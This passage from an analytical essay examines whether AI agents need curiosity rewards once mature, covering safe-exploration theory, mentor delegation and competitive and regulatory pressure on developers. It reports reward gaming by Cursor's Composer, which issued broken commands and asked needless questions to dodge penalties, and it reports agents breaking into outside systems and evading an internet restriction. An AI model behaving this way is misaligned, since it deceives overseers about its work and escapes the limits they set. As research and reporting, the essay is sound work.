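Branwen expects that a large population of agents could do without individual curiosity. They could learn from the record of human behaviour, including videos of foolish stunts, or practise in many varied simulations. They could also pool what they learn, since a company can copy one robot's weights into every new robot. Kittens have to play because adult cats can't pass on their hunting skills this way.

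In the coin game, this could sacrifice very little reward. Suppose 1,000 copies of an agent play with the same two coins and share every result. One copy acts as a scout and tosses coin 2 at every step, and the rest toss coin 2 whenever coin 2 won on the previous step. With a replacement chance of 0.001, the scout earns 0.5 per step, but the group averages about 0.899, compared with 0.894 for a lone prober and 0.9 for an agent that can always see which kind of coin is on the table.

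In this arrangement, 999 copies never need to explore, but the fleet still needs a scout, which its operators have to assign or the copies have to agree to supply. Branwen suggests giving each copy a different hypothesis drawn from the fleet's shared beliefs. The copy would act on its hypothesis until it succeeded or failed, and the shared model would learn from the result. Individual copies would look like fanatics, but the population would explore efficiently. However, copies with the same weights are likely to share the same blind spots. If their shared beliefs gave zero probability to the coin being replaced, no copy would ever draw that hypothesis.

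Pooling also depends on the copies facing the same problem. If each of the 1,000 agents had its own coin 2, the scout's results wouldn't help the others, but a thousand coding agents that use the same software library can share nearly everything they learn about it.

Human data have a similar limit. They cover only what people have tried and recorded, and an agent that learned from them alone would be like Ostrovski and colleagues' passive agent. Adding some of the agent's own experience should help, and that experience can correct overestimated action values without deliberate exploration.

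### Exploring after an alarm

An agent could also exploit until something goes wrong and then start to explore. Yang's detector, which registered a doubling of gravity within 1,000 frames, could trigger the switch. The agent might then raise its exploration noise, as Grieco and colleagues did for the robot arm with the locked joint. Such an agent would lose almost nothing to exploration while its environment stayed the same.

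A change off the agent's path won't set off the alarm, so the alarm would never go off for the agent stuck on coin 1. An agent might still learn of such changes indirectly if they tend to accompany changes it does notice. For example, the laundry robot can try its locked door in one minute, and would save 200 minutes if the door were open. If the robot thinks there is a 0.2 per cent chance that the door is now open, trying it saves 0.4 minutes on average, which is less than the minute it takes. But if the robot then finds the furniture rearranged and raises its estimate to 5 per cent, trying the door saves 10 minutes on average.

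An alarm indicates that something has changed but not how far the change extends. Torrey's courier, for example, tried every other route when the best one hadn't changed. A good response would first test whether one route or all of them had become worse.

### How far each substitute goes

The table compares the substitutes on each of the three losses. Combining them would fill several of the gaps.

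| Substitute | Outdated world model | Loss of plasticity | New situations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instrumental information-seeking | Recovers changes on or off the path, if the agent thinks them possible and worth checking | No direct help | Strong, because the agent can experiment when it needs to |
| Scheduled retraining | Recovers changes that appear in the data, after a delay | Helps if developers restore fresh weights | Helps only with situations that the new data cover |
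| Separate explorer | Recovers changes on or off the path, if the explorer works in the same world | Unclear, since it mainly changes the data | Gives broader experience, but no experiments on the spot |
| Shared human or fleet data | Recovers changes that others have met and that apply to this agent | No direct help | Good if someone has met a similar situation |
| Exploration after an alarm | Recovers changes on the path, and off it only when the two are linked | Raising the noise helped the robot arm to adapt | Good if the alarm responds to unfamiliar situations as well as failures |

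Recovering plasticity depends least on curiosity, because the remedies that work best change the network, not the agent's motives. In new situations, instrumental information-seeking is hard to replace, since an agent can't learn from data collected beforehand what a particular unfamiliar door will do. But the agent can try the door without a curiosity reward, simply because it wants to get through, just as the models playing ARC-AGI-3 pressed keys in order to win.

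A curiosity reward is hardest to replace when something changes off the agent's path, nobody else has recorded the change, and the agent is wrongly sure that nothing has changed. Designers can make this case rarer by training agents in worlds that change and by telling them to recheck important assumptions from time to time. The size of the loss depends on what the agent misses. A two-minute shortcut hardly matters, but a research agent that has wrongly ruled out the best material for a solar cell could spend years improving the second best.

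## The risks and costs of continuing to explore

In the coin game, a failed probe wasted only one toss. Real experiments often do more damage, and any task reward lost to them reduces the capability cost of stopping exploration.

Some of the losses are small and steady. The arm with the locked joint needed about 91 hours of movement to recover, which would cause significant wear on a physical arm, and recommenders that explore too much annoy their users. Kumar and colleagues point out that limited computing power restricts how much an agent can retain, so storing what it finds by exploring leaves less room for other things.

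These losses end soon after exploration stops, but others are permanent. A household robot that tries a new cleaner on a marble floor can stain it permanently, and one that tests whether it can manage the cellar stairs may fall and be damaged beyond repair. The capability cost includes only task reward, so it may not reflect harm to the owner or a bystander.

### Traps

A trap is a situation that an agent can enter but never leave, and in which it does badly from then on. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives a simple example. An agent earns 1 per step as long as it takes action A, but if it ever takes action B, it earns 0 forever, whatever it does next. In a second environment, the two actions are swapped. An agent that starts with no knowledge can't tell which environment it is in before it acts, so any algorithm does badly in at least one of them.

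Most guarantees about learning agents assume that there are no traps or that someone resets the agent after each attempt. Kosoy notes that algorithms with such guarantees typically enter every trap they meet, which is acceptable in a video game but not in surgery.

### Why some agents have to try everything

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, show that the danger is hard to avoid for a broad class of agents. They consider agents that can't rule out in advance any computable environment, meaning one whose probabilities a computer program could calculate. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every such environment $\nu$,

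$$V^*_\nu(h_{<t}) - V^\pi_\nu(h_{<t}) \to 0 \quad \text{with probability 1.}$$

Here $h_{<t}$ is everything that has happened to the agent so far, $V^\pi_\nu$ is its expected discounted reward from now on, and $V^*_\nu$ is the highest expected discounted reward any policy could achieve from the same point. A weakly asymptotically optimal agent only has to close the gap between these two values on average over time.

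This is a weak standard because it ignores past mistakes. An agent stuck in a trap meets it, since no policy could do better from there. Vanishing regret is more demanding because it compares the agent with one that never fell into the trap.

The proof also needs what Cohen and colleagues call the No Heaven Assumption, that no course of action in the real environment leads to near-maximal reward forever. Suppose a strongly optimal agent has pulled a certain lever 50 times and then gives it up for good. Some other computable environment matches the real one exactly, except that the 51st pull brings maximal reward forever. The agent would have the same experience in both, so it would give up the lever there too and fall short of the best policy forever. A strongly optimal agent must be optimal in every computable environment, so it must pull the lever a 51st time. The same reasoning applies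 to every later pull, and to any computable plan in any recognizable situation that keeps recurring.

Suppose that one of these plans has at least a probability $\varepsilon$ of destroying the agent each time it is tried. The agent's chance of surviving $k$ attempts is then at most $(1-\varepsilon)^k$. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.001, that is at most 37 per cent after 1,000 attempts and less than 0.01 per cent after 10,000. So, with probability 1, the agent is eventually destroyed or runs out of opportunities to be destroyed. Cohen and colleagues call an agent with no such opportunities left "incapacitated", because an agent in the real world can't lose every means of destroying itself without losing much of its ability. They give the example of mental hospitals, where even a pen can be dangerous. A chess program would not be harmed by having no way to destroy itself.

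The theorem holds for any event, not only the agent's destruction. If the agent keeps having opportunities to burn down its owner's house, it will eventually do that too. The conclusion is slightly weaker for weakly optimal agents, which may never do it if the opportunities become ever rarer, even if they never stop.

Exploring less over time doesn't help. Two of the best-known agents of this kind, BayesExp and Inq, explore to gain information, much as an agent with a curiosity reward would. They explore less often as there is less to learn, but they never stop for good.

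### Agents that can stop

The theorem concerns an agent that acts forever, and it doesn't give a time by which the disaster must happen. A robot that runs for six months may never reach the fatal attempt. More importantly, few agents need to be optimal in every computable environment. An agent with a finite aim, such as inventing one better solar cell, can refuse the 51st pull and still succeed. A curiosity reward doesn't by itself make an agent asymptotically optimal, so the theorem doesn't show that every curious agent ends in disaster.

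Cohen and colleagues give an example of an agent that sensibly stops exploring. It can take a safe action that gives a reward of 0.5 per step or try a second action, which may at some point start to give 1 per step. The agent thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the second action will never give a reward and a 25 per cent chance that it already does, with the rest spread over later starting dates. Its discount factor is 0.9. On a scale where the safe action is worth 0.5, trying the second action once at the outset is worth 0.5875. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, it becomes 99 per cent sure that the action will never give a reward. Another try is then worth at most about 0.455, so the agent should stop.

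This agent weighs its beliefs by probability rather than requiring a guarantee, so it may miss something good. As a child, one of the three researchers wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tested it, though it bothered him that he might be missing out.

### How much risk a probe is worth

The coin game shows how small the risk has to be. With a replacement chance of 0.001 per step, a probing cycle gains about 23.6 more than tossing coin 1 for the same time. Suppose that each return to coin 2 also has a probability $p$ of ending the agent, which has $H$ steps left and would otherwise earn at least 0.8 on each. The probe is worthwhile only if

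$$p \times 0.8H < 23.6, \quad \text{or} \quad p < \frac{29.5}{H}.$$

With a million steps ahead, the risk per probe must be below about 3 in 100,000. An agent probing on the usual schedule would make about 4,000 probes in that time, and at a risk of 3 in 100,000 each, it would have about an 11 per cent chance of not reaching the last step.

With only 10,000 steps left, the agent can accept a risk of about 3 in 1,000 per probe. This reverses the earlier advice that an agent with a long life ahead should explore more, because when a probe can be fatal, a longer future also means more to lose. An agent facing a risk of 1 in 10,000 per probe should stay with coin 1 until it has fewer than about 300,000 steps left. If the accident would also harm people or property, making the total loss ten times as great, the acceptable risk would be a tenth as large.

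The agent also has to know $p$, which is too small for it to estimate by probing. To be 95 per cent confident that the risk is below 3 in 100,000, it would need about 100,000 probes without an accident, 25 times as many as it would make in a million steps. A large fleet could make that many, but only by exposing its members to the risk. In practice, the estimate has to come from another source.

### Letting a mentor explore

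An agent can leave exploration to a person who already knows the dangers. Cohen and colleagues designed an agent, Mentee, that never explores by itself. The more it expects to learn from letting a mentor act for a while, the more likely it is to hand over control. Otherwise it takes the action that looks best given its current beliefs. Because there is only a finite amount to learn, the chance of a handover approaches zero, and Mentee eventually gets at least as much reward as the mentor would from the same position.

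In a test of Mentee on a ten-by-ten grid, each square had a 20 per cent chance of being a trap that gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and otherwise moved at random. Over 20 simulated runs, Mentee earned more on average than its mentor, and more than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. It handed control to its mentor on about 7 per cent of steps. The guarantee covers only exploration, so Mentee can still destroy itself while exploiting if it wrongly predicts that an action is safe.

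Kosoy's agent is more cautious. It acts only when it is confident that the action is safe, and otherwise delegates to an advisor. If the advisor takes only safe actions and has some chance of taking the best one, the agent approaches the best possible reward, even if the advisor is mediocre. An agent that plans 10,000 times further ahead needs only about ten times as many delegations. However, the proof requires a finite number of hypotheses about the world and a finite number of situations, and the second requirement doesn't fit a household robot, which never sees exactly the same kitchen twice.

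Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) drop that restriction in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*. They multiply the chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step, so an agent that is 99.9 per cent safe per step has a 37 per cent chance of surviving 1,000 steps. They find that, in the worst case, an agent that asks for help less and less often is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe, even if its mentor never would. The agent can do well if the mentor's behaviour is simple enough to learn and what is safe in one situation is usually safe in similar ones.

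On those assumptions, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, prove that an agent can also earn nearly as much reward as its mentor while asking for help less and less often. Nobody resets the agent, and its regret is measured from the starting point it shares with the mentor, so falling into a trap counts against it. The guarantee weakens quickly as situations get more complicated. If describing a situation takes $n$ numbers, the bound on total regret over $T$ steps grows like $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$. Halving the bound on regret per step then takes 16 times as many steps when $n$ is 1 and about 4 million times as many when $n$ is 10.

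None of these agents needs a curiosity reward, though designers have to build in the rule for when to ask. A mentor is less useful for finding changes that nobody knows about. If the mentor always takes the old laundry route, neither Mentee nor Kosoy's agent is guaranteed to find the door the owner has unlocked.

### Keeping reward above a baseline

Where mistakes are expensive but recoverable, designers can instead limit the total loss. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, studied a company that wants to try new strategies while keeping its revenue above a fixed baseline at all times. The usual rule, for an agent whose familiar action $b$ pays $r(b)$, is

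$$\sum_{i=1}^{t} r(a_i) \ge (1-\alpha)\, t\, r(b) \quad \text{at every step } t,$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of reward that the company is willing to lose. Each step spent on the familiar action adds to a budget, which the agent can later spend on experiments.

In the coin game, coin 1 is the baseline. If $\alpha$ is 1 per cent, the agent builds up an allowance for losses of 0.008 per step and uses about 0.79 on a failed probe, so it can fail about once every 100 steps. The best schedule probes 130 steps after each failure, so the rule hardly restricts it. Even with $\alpha$ at 0.1 per cent, an agent that probes 1,000 steps after each failure earns 0.877 per step, compared with 0.894 for the best schedule and 0.8 for never probing. In this game, at least, the agent can get most of the benefit of exploring with a very low tolerance for loss.

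This works because a failed probe leaves the agent where it was. In *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020) extended the rule to agents whose actions have lasting consequences. For these agents, a probe that looks harmless can lead somewhere that even the familiar policy does badly, so returning to that policy may not rebuild the budget straight away. Their algorithm still satisfies the rule with high probability and keeps learning, but they assume that the agent can get from any situation to any other. This assumption excludes traps such as the stairs, so the method offers no protection against them.

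Later versions differ in how often they check the rule. *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* considers checks at set times, such as when a manager reviews results every few days. *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* (2023) does not allow any attempt to do much worse than the baseline, however well earlier attempts went. That suits a hospital better than a shop, since a patient gains nothing from the good results of earlier patients.

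### Simulation and recent work on safe exploration

An agent can crash in a simulator any number of times, and 100,000 trial probes may take only minutes. But they establish a risk below 3 in 100,000 only if the simulator models fatal accidents that reliably. Kosoy argues that simulations of spacecraft or surgery may miss some intricacies of the physical world. Plaut and colleagues add that a sufficiently general agent will eventually meet situations that nothing in the laboratory prepared it for.

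Several recent methods therefore start from simulation or past data and then explore cautiously in the real world. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) give an agent a cautious policy trained in a simulator or on recorded data, alongside the policy it is learning. Before each action, the agent adds the harm done so far to a pessimistic estimate of the harm that would follow if it took the action and then switched to the cautious policy. If the total reaches a set limit, the cautious policy takes over.

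The agent plans inside its world model, with a bonus for going where the model is uncertain. This curiosity reward shrinks as the model improves, and the safety check overrides it. Wendl and colleagues tested the method on a remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres. Across five training runs, the car ended up earning about twice as much reward as the cautious policy and stayed within the harm limit throughout. The method requires a cautious policy that is already safe and a reset before each attempt. It limits expected total harm but not the chance of entering a particular dangerous state. Wendl and colleagues leave limiting that chance, and learning without resets, to future work.

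In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) report safe and efficient exploration without an explicit exploration bonus, in simulation and on real robots. Their agent draws several plausible versions of how the world works and chooses behaviour that is safe in all of them.

Other guarantees require prior knowledge or weaken as learning continues. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (2026) starts from a set of states known to be safe and assumes a limit on how fast safety can change with distance. If a robot has a safety margin of 0.5 at one spot, and the margin can fall by at most 0.1 per metre, it can safely explore up to five metres away. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) proves that every policy its agent tries keeps a safety margin with probability at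 least $1-T\delta$, where $T$ is the number of rounds of learning and $\delta$ is a small chance of error in each. If $\delta$ is one in a million, the guaranteed probability is 99.9 per cent for 1,000 rounds but falls to zero for a million.

For a mature agent, the main gap is that the proofs by Wendl and colleagues and in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* assume a world that doesn't change. In both, the agent narrows its estimates as data come in and never widens them. A robot that had learned the kitchen floor was safe when dry would keep trusting it after someone waxed it. Designers could make the robot discount old data, as algorithms for bandit problems that change over time do, but it would then be less certain of what is safe and would fall back on its cautious policy more often.

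## Whether competition pushes developers to keep curiosity on

Byrnes's precaution protects people only if the developers of the most capable agents take it, and those developers compete. Suppose one company switches off its agent's curiosity reward and the agent gets worse, while a rival leaves its on. Customers move to the rival, and the first company must switch curiosity back on or lose the market.

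This argument needs four premises:

1. Stopping exploration costs capability that buyers notice.
2. No substitute recovers that capability at a similar cost.
3. At least one competitor will not stop.
4. No law or agreement prevents that competitor from carrying on.

All four have to be true of the same practice, and a company can continue one kind of exploring or learning without the others. A robot maker could collect video from every house its robots work in and never retrain the robots. It could instead retrain them every night on routine errands, or reward them for examining anything unfamiliar. Competition might push the company towards some of these practices and away from others.

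### Branwen's case for agents

Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* makes a well-known argument that competition puts pressure on developers. He opposes a proposal to make AI safe by building it only as a tool that works out answers and leaves people to approve and carry out any action. Google Maps is the usual example, since it suggests a route but doesn't drive the car.

His economic argument is that people slow a process down. If human checking takes up a share $h$ of the time, speeding up everything else can make the process at most $1/h$ times as fast. A trading program whose human overseer accounts for half of the delay can become at most twice as fast. People also begin to add mistakes. In chess matches between teams of humans and computers, players at first improved on their program's choices, but from around 2007 teams increasingly won by exploiting the other side's human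 errors, including mouse slips.

Branwen also argues that agents learn better than tools because they can choose what to learn from. Suppose a potter wants to find, to the nearest degree, the temperature within a 1,000-degree range at which a glaze cracks. Firing pots at random temperatures would take on the order of 1,000 tests, while always testing the middle of the remaining range takes ten. A program that learns from a fixed record of someone else's firings can't choose its tests. Records of expert work also leave out the worst mistakes, because experts avoid them, so a model trained on those records never sees their consequences.

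He adds a short proof that an agent need never be worse than a tool, because it can always behave like one when taking actions doesn't help. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when to hold back, and a future long enough for the gains from exploring to outweigh the losses. The second condition can fail, as in the coin game, where an agent due for replacement in 50 steps should leave coin 2 alone.

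None of this requires a curiosity reward, since an agent without one will still test the middle of the range if it needs to know when the glaze cracks. Branwen comes closest to the subject when he mentions Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with rewards so rare that an agent making occasional random moves almost never reaches one. Better exploration helps a great deal there, but the agent is a beginner, and Byrnes would leave a beginner's curiosity on. Branwen also expects that a large fleet could manage without curious individuals, as he argued in his essay on sleep and play.

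He also grants that regulation, fear of rare disasters and worry about many systems failing at once may slow or stop the adoption of agents, though he expects the pressure to persist. His reading list includes Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), which argues instead that specialised tools win economically despite the advantages of agency.

### Pressure to gather new data

Buyers notice when a system lacks current or local information. On FinCutBench's earnings questions, a model's recall fell sharply after its knowledge cutoff, and a company's own habits may never have been in the training text. Tech.eu's *Devotion AI Labs emerges from stealth to rethink enterprise AI* (2026) reports that only a few experts hold much of a firm's know-how. The firm's models don't learn it, so staff have to guide them repeatedly, as they would a new employee. This leads to lower accuracy, more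 supervision and wasted computation.

The article also cites a McKinsey survey of 1,719 executives, in which 80 per cent said AI had made them more productive but only 37 per cent said it had contributed to their organisation's earnings. That gap could have many causes, and Devotion AI Labs sells a product meant to address the one it emphasises. The product monitors how a company works and rewrites each request before passing it to a leading model. The learning happens in a smaller system alongside the leading model, which stays unchanged.

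The first and third premises therefore look sound for gathering new data. A company that refused to collect any would fall behind, and many competitors collect it. But nobody proposes to stop companies from collecting new data, so this conclusion is of little use to someone worried about Byrnes's plan.

Competitors' ordinary business data also miss many changes that the agent's own actions don't reveal. Suppose ten retailers use purchasing agents that never ask a supplier for a discount again after one refusal. All ten keep paying the old price, so customers comparing them see no sign of a missed discount. If an eleventh retailer's agent asks once a year and gets 5 per cent off, that retailer can undercut the others. Failing to explore therefore puts a company at a competitive disadvantage only after a competitor has explored successfully, and the eleventh agent needed no curiosity reward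 to do so because it was seeking a lower price.

Buyers may also judge too early. If no door opened during a four-week trial, the laundry robot that spent five minutes a week trying other routes would finish 20 minutes behind its rival. A customer choosing based on that trial would buy the robot that had stopped exploring.

### Products that learn from their users

Pressure to keep updating an agent's weights is easier to study, because at least one company does it on a large scale. Cursor makes a code editor with built-in AI. One of its models, Tab, predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion, which the programmer can accept with a keystroke. It handles more than 400 million requests a day. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explains how the company trains it on the results. In the simplest version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a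 rejected one loses 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If a suggestion has a chance $p$ of being accepted, showing it earns on average

$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25,$$

so the model does best by showing only suggestions with more than a 25 per cent chance.

Cursor then releases the updated model, observes how users react, and trains again. Each round takes one and a half to two hours. The resulting model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a rate 28 per cent higher. The number of accepted suggestions therefore hardly changed ($0.79 \times 1.28 \approx 1.01$), and the gain came from interrupting users less often. If users had previously rejected 70 of every 100 suggestions, they would now see 79 and reject about 49.

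The method depends on exploration noise. Without it, a model that showed nothing in a certain situation would never learn that users had begun to want a suggestion there. Trying a suggestion with a 20 per cent chance of acceptance loses only 0.05 of reward on average, so Cursor can do it occasionally. A company that updates weights in this way therefore has a commercial reason to keep some exploration noise in its product. The reward still comes entirely from what users do, with nothing added for novelty.

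Cursor later applied the approach to Composer, a model that carries out longer coding tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, a report from March 2026, describe a cycle of about five hours:

1. Cursor collects billions of tokens of interactions with the current model.
2. It turns users' reactions into rewards and adjusts all the weights.
3. It runs the new version through a set of tests to catch any serious decline.
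4. If the results are good, it releases the new version to users.

In A/B tests, the share of the model's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28 per cent, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 per cent, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3 per cent. A buyer might notice the shorter delay. The other changes are small, though they could add up if later rounds kept producing them. Learning from users helped in these tests, but the report doesn't compare Composer with a model retrained every few months on the same data, so it doesn't establish that a company has to update its model several times a day.

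Speed matters to Cursor partly because its training method works best on data produced by the current version of the model. Older data make it harder to improve the model without overshooting. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become rarer but more informative as agents take on longer tasks, because users will return only every few hours and will judge a finished piece of work instead of a single edit.

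Live learning creates its own problems. Cursor at first discarded cases where Composer had issued an invalid command, so Composer learned to issue broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid a bad score. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. An observer might have mistaken the extra questions for curiosity. Cursor noticed that Composer was editing less and less, and changed the reward.

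### Selling frozen models and replacing them

Most of the industry has so far competed without keeping exploration on after deployment. Jain notes that most other providers train on fixed datasets or with paid labellers and release a new model every few months. GitHub, whose Copilot offers a feature much like Tab, also uses reinforcement learning, but its users get the results in successive releases, including several major model updates since launch.

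As a rough calculation, suppose learning from users improves a product by 2 per cent a month, and a rival instead puts the same kind of data into a new release every three months. The rival is level on the day of a release and 6 per cent behind just before the next one, so it is about 3 per cent behind on average. A better underlying model could easily make up that difference, given how far scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from one OpenAI model to the next in 2026. On these figures the second premise fails, because replacing the model frequently recovers most of the loss.

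Developers would have a stronger reason to keep learning on in deployment if conditions changed faster than they could release updates, or if each customer needed something different. Automation World's *Deep Learning Software Upgrade* (2026) describes a continual-learning feature from the German company MVTec that lets factory inspection software adapt as production changes. A factory that alters its parts every week can't wait for a quarterly release. Jackson and colleagues hope to adapt Composer to particular organisations, which a single release for everyone can't do.

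Some buyers may prefer a product that doesn't change. A bank that has spent two months testing a model would have to decide how much of that testing still applies after an overnight update. Noeri, an American start-up, addresses this by asking customers to approve changes. According to Inc. Russia, its systems analyse their own mistakes, correct their instructions, change the order in which they use tools and retrain individual models where necessary, but they first explain each proposed change to the customer's staff and seek their approval. Branwen's point about human delay applies here. If staff took a day to approve each update, a five-hour cycle would take 29 hours.

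Researchers are also looking for a compromise between frozen weights and constant updating. Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It* describes a method that Google Research presented in October 2026. The model holds new information in temporary memory while in use. During a scheduled offline phase, it moves that information into previously unused parameters, then rehearses on examples it generates itself. In one test, the model learned to translate into a series of unfamiliar languages with almost no loss on the earlier ones, whereas ordinary retraining had made it forget them. Google has published the method as research but hasn't announced it in a product. If it works at scale, updating weights will become cheaper, and more companies will have a reason to do it.

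### Money behind agents that keep learning

Investors have put large sums into companies that intend to go further. The biggest is Ineffable Intelligence, a London company founded by David Silver, who helped build DeepMind's game-playing programs. Kahn (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* that it raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of about $5 billion, Europe's largest first round of venture funding to date.

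| Company | Funding | What it intends to build |
|---|---|---|
| Ineffable Intelligence | $1.1 billion raised | Agents that learn by trial and error, with little or no human data |
| Core Automation | Seeking $500 million to $1 billion | Models that learn continuously from experience and need 100 times less data |
| Noeri | $110 million raised | Business systems that improve in use, with staff approving the changes |

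The figures for Core Automation come from The Decoder's *Two startups want to replace how AI learns*. Core Automation's founder, Jerry Tworek, formerly of OpenAI, considers continuous learning essential for general AI. Richard Sutton, who devised Dyna, has also started a company, Oak Lab, which hopes one day to build an agent that runs on 20 watts of power (Nichols, 2026, *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab*). In *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, an interview with the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, Sutton and his co-founder Khurram Javed argue that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent's picture of it will always be approximate and the agent has to keep correcting it. Sutton finds the phrase "continual learning" odd because he thinks all learning is continual.

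These commitments support the third premise for updating weights. The companies are unlikely to all agree to stop, because several of them plan to sell systems that learn after deployment. But their plans are mostly untested in the market. Noeri hasn't published its revenue, its number of paying customers or any independent comparison with other systems. Ineffable will train its agents in simulated environments, according to City AM's *Former Deepmind star lands $1.1bn backing for AI startup*, so its funding is better evidence of how the agents will begin learning than of what they will do once customers have them.

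Competition can even discourage research on continuous learning. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup* reports Tworek's view that such fundamental research is no longer possible at a company as commercial as OpenAI. If he's right, the pressure to improve next quarter's product kept an established developer from pursuing this research, and only investors willing to wait for a return would pay for it.

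### Voluntary restraint

The fourth premise concerns what might hold a competitor back, and one possibility is self-restraint. Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, whatever its rivals did. In February 2026 it dropped that unconditional pledge when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary safety rules. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is unusually direct evidence of competitive pressure, since the company made its own caution depend on how far ahead it was.

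There was also evidence on the other side that year. In August, OpenAI said it had put a two-week pause on reinforcement learning meant to prepare its latest models for release. Anthropic said the same month that it had paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. Both pauses followed incidents in which the companies' agents broke into other organisations' systems. In September, OpenAI paused further training of its most capable models after one of its agents got round a restriction on internet access. The company said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

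Reinforcement learning is the stage at which agents try things out, so both companies gave up exploration for a time while rivals could have carried on. That is evidence against the idea that competition always keeps developers exploring. But the companies stopped training future models without making the products their customers were already using any less capable. The pauses were also temporary. A company that switched off a curiosity reward for good would accept a smaller loss, but the loss would last as long as its rivals kept their curiosity rewards on.

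### Laws on systems that learn after sale

Law can matter even when every buyer is well informed, because a buyer doesn't bear all the harm an exploring agent does. Suppose a curious household robot saves its owner 20 euros' worth of time a year and causes 5 euros of extra wear, but its experiments with the plumbing do 30 euros of damage a year to the flat below. The owner will buy the curious robot because it leaves them 15 euros better off, although the owner and the neighbour together are 15 euros worse off. If the law makes the manufacturer pay for the neighbour's damage, the manufacturer will add the 30 euros to the price, and the cautious robot will sell better.

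The European Union's 2024 Product Liability Directive requires courts to consider the effect of any ability to keep learning after sale when they decide whether a product was defective.

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act deals with such systems more directly, though mainly with those it classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses whether someone should get credit. Before selling a high-risk system, a provider must put it through a conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the Act's requirements, and must repeat the assessment after a substantial modification. If a system continues to learn, its changes don't count as substantial when the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation for the first assessment. Providers must also reduce, as far as possible, the risk that a learning system's biased outputs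 influence its later inputs, the feedback loop that recommenders face. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, works on a similar principle. Since a change in the law in December 2022, a manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with its device. For devices that use AI, the FDA's December 2024 guidance recommends that the plan describe the planned changes, set out a protocol for making and testing them, and assess their benefits and risks. For example, the manufacturer of software that looks for tumours in scans might plan to retrain it on images from a new brand of scanner, test it on a fixed set of cases, and release the new version only if it misses no more tumours than the old one. Once the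 FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. A significant change outside the plan still needs a new application.

Neither set of rules forbids updating weights, but both make it much easier for a company that can say beforehand what will change and how it will check the result. A company can readily do this with scheduled retraining, but it is hard with a curiosity reward, which is meant to lead the agent to things its designers didn't think to list. The rules therefore give companies some reason to prefer planned updates to open-ended exploration in medicine and, once the duties apply, in the EU's high-risk uses. They give hardly any to the makers of coding assistants and video recommenders, which they don't normally cover. The fourth premise is roughly true for the products in which live learning has gone furthest.

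### Pressure to keep a curiosity reward

The evidence for the last of the three conclusions is weaker. Cursor's results come from ordinary task reward plus a little randomness. The new companies have committed to learning from experience, which an agent can do without a novelty bonus. The best commercial evidence for a curiosity reward is still the recommender with a bonus for new interests, but that recommender couldn't plan its own experiments as a mature agent could.

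If Byrnes is right that removing the curiosity drive eventually improves a system, competition favours his proposal. An agent with the drive left on would waste time on irrelevant surprises, so rival developers would remove the drive for commercial reasons, even if they didn't care about safety. If he is slightly wrong, the loss might be too small to make customers switch. Competition threatens the proposal only if a mature agent loses a lot without the drive and substitutes don't make up the loss. The main case where this could happen is an agent that is wrongly sure nothing has changed in a part of the world that nobody else has checked. Buyers would seldom notice that loss, because they wouldn't have checked either.

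A/B tests might make removing curiosity look better than it is, because the few agents that stopped exploring would still benefit from what the rest discovered. A developer misled by this might remove curiosity from all its agents and lose those discoveries, and rivals that kept exploring would not share theirs.

Competition could do more harm by delaying when developers turn curiosity off. Suppose a curiosity reward keeps improving an agent for the first ten months of training, but the agent becomes capable enough to be dangerous with it after six. A developer that switches the reward off at six months will have a weaker agent for the next four months than a rival that leaves it on. Byrnes admits that he doesn't know when programmers should turn the drive off. A company can measure when the drive stops improving performance but may have no test for when it becomes dangerous, so under competitive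 pressure it will tend to keep the drive on until performance stops improving. Byrnes's claim that the drive eventually becomes unnecessary doesn't solve this problem, because the drive may become dangerous first.

The pressure to keep curiosity on would probably be greatest for developers who want an agent with no fixed task. An agent built to design a better solar cell can judge a question by whether the answer would help with the cell. The Decoder quotes Ineffable's aim of building an "endlessly learning superintelligence that self-discovers the foundations of all knowledge". Almost any discovery would serve that aim, so a reward for learning something new is close to being the task reward. A company with this aim could hardly remove its agent's curiosity without changing the agent's purpose. It would also have trouble deciding when the agent was competent enough to turn curiosity off,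 because there would always be more to learn.
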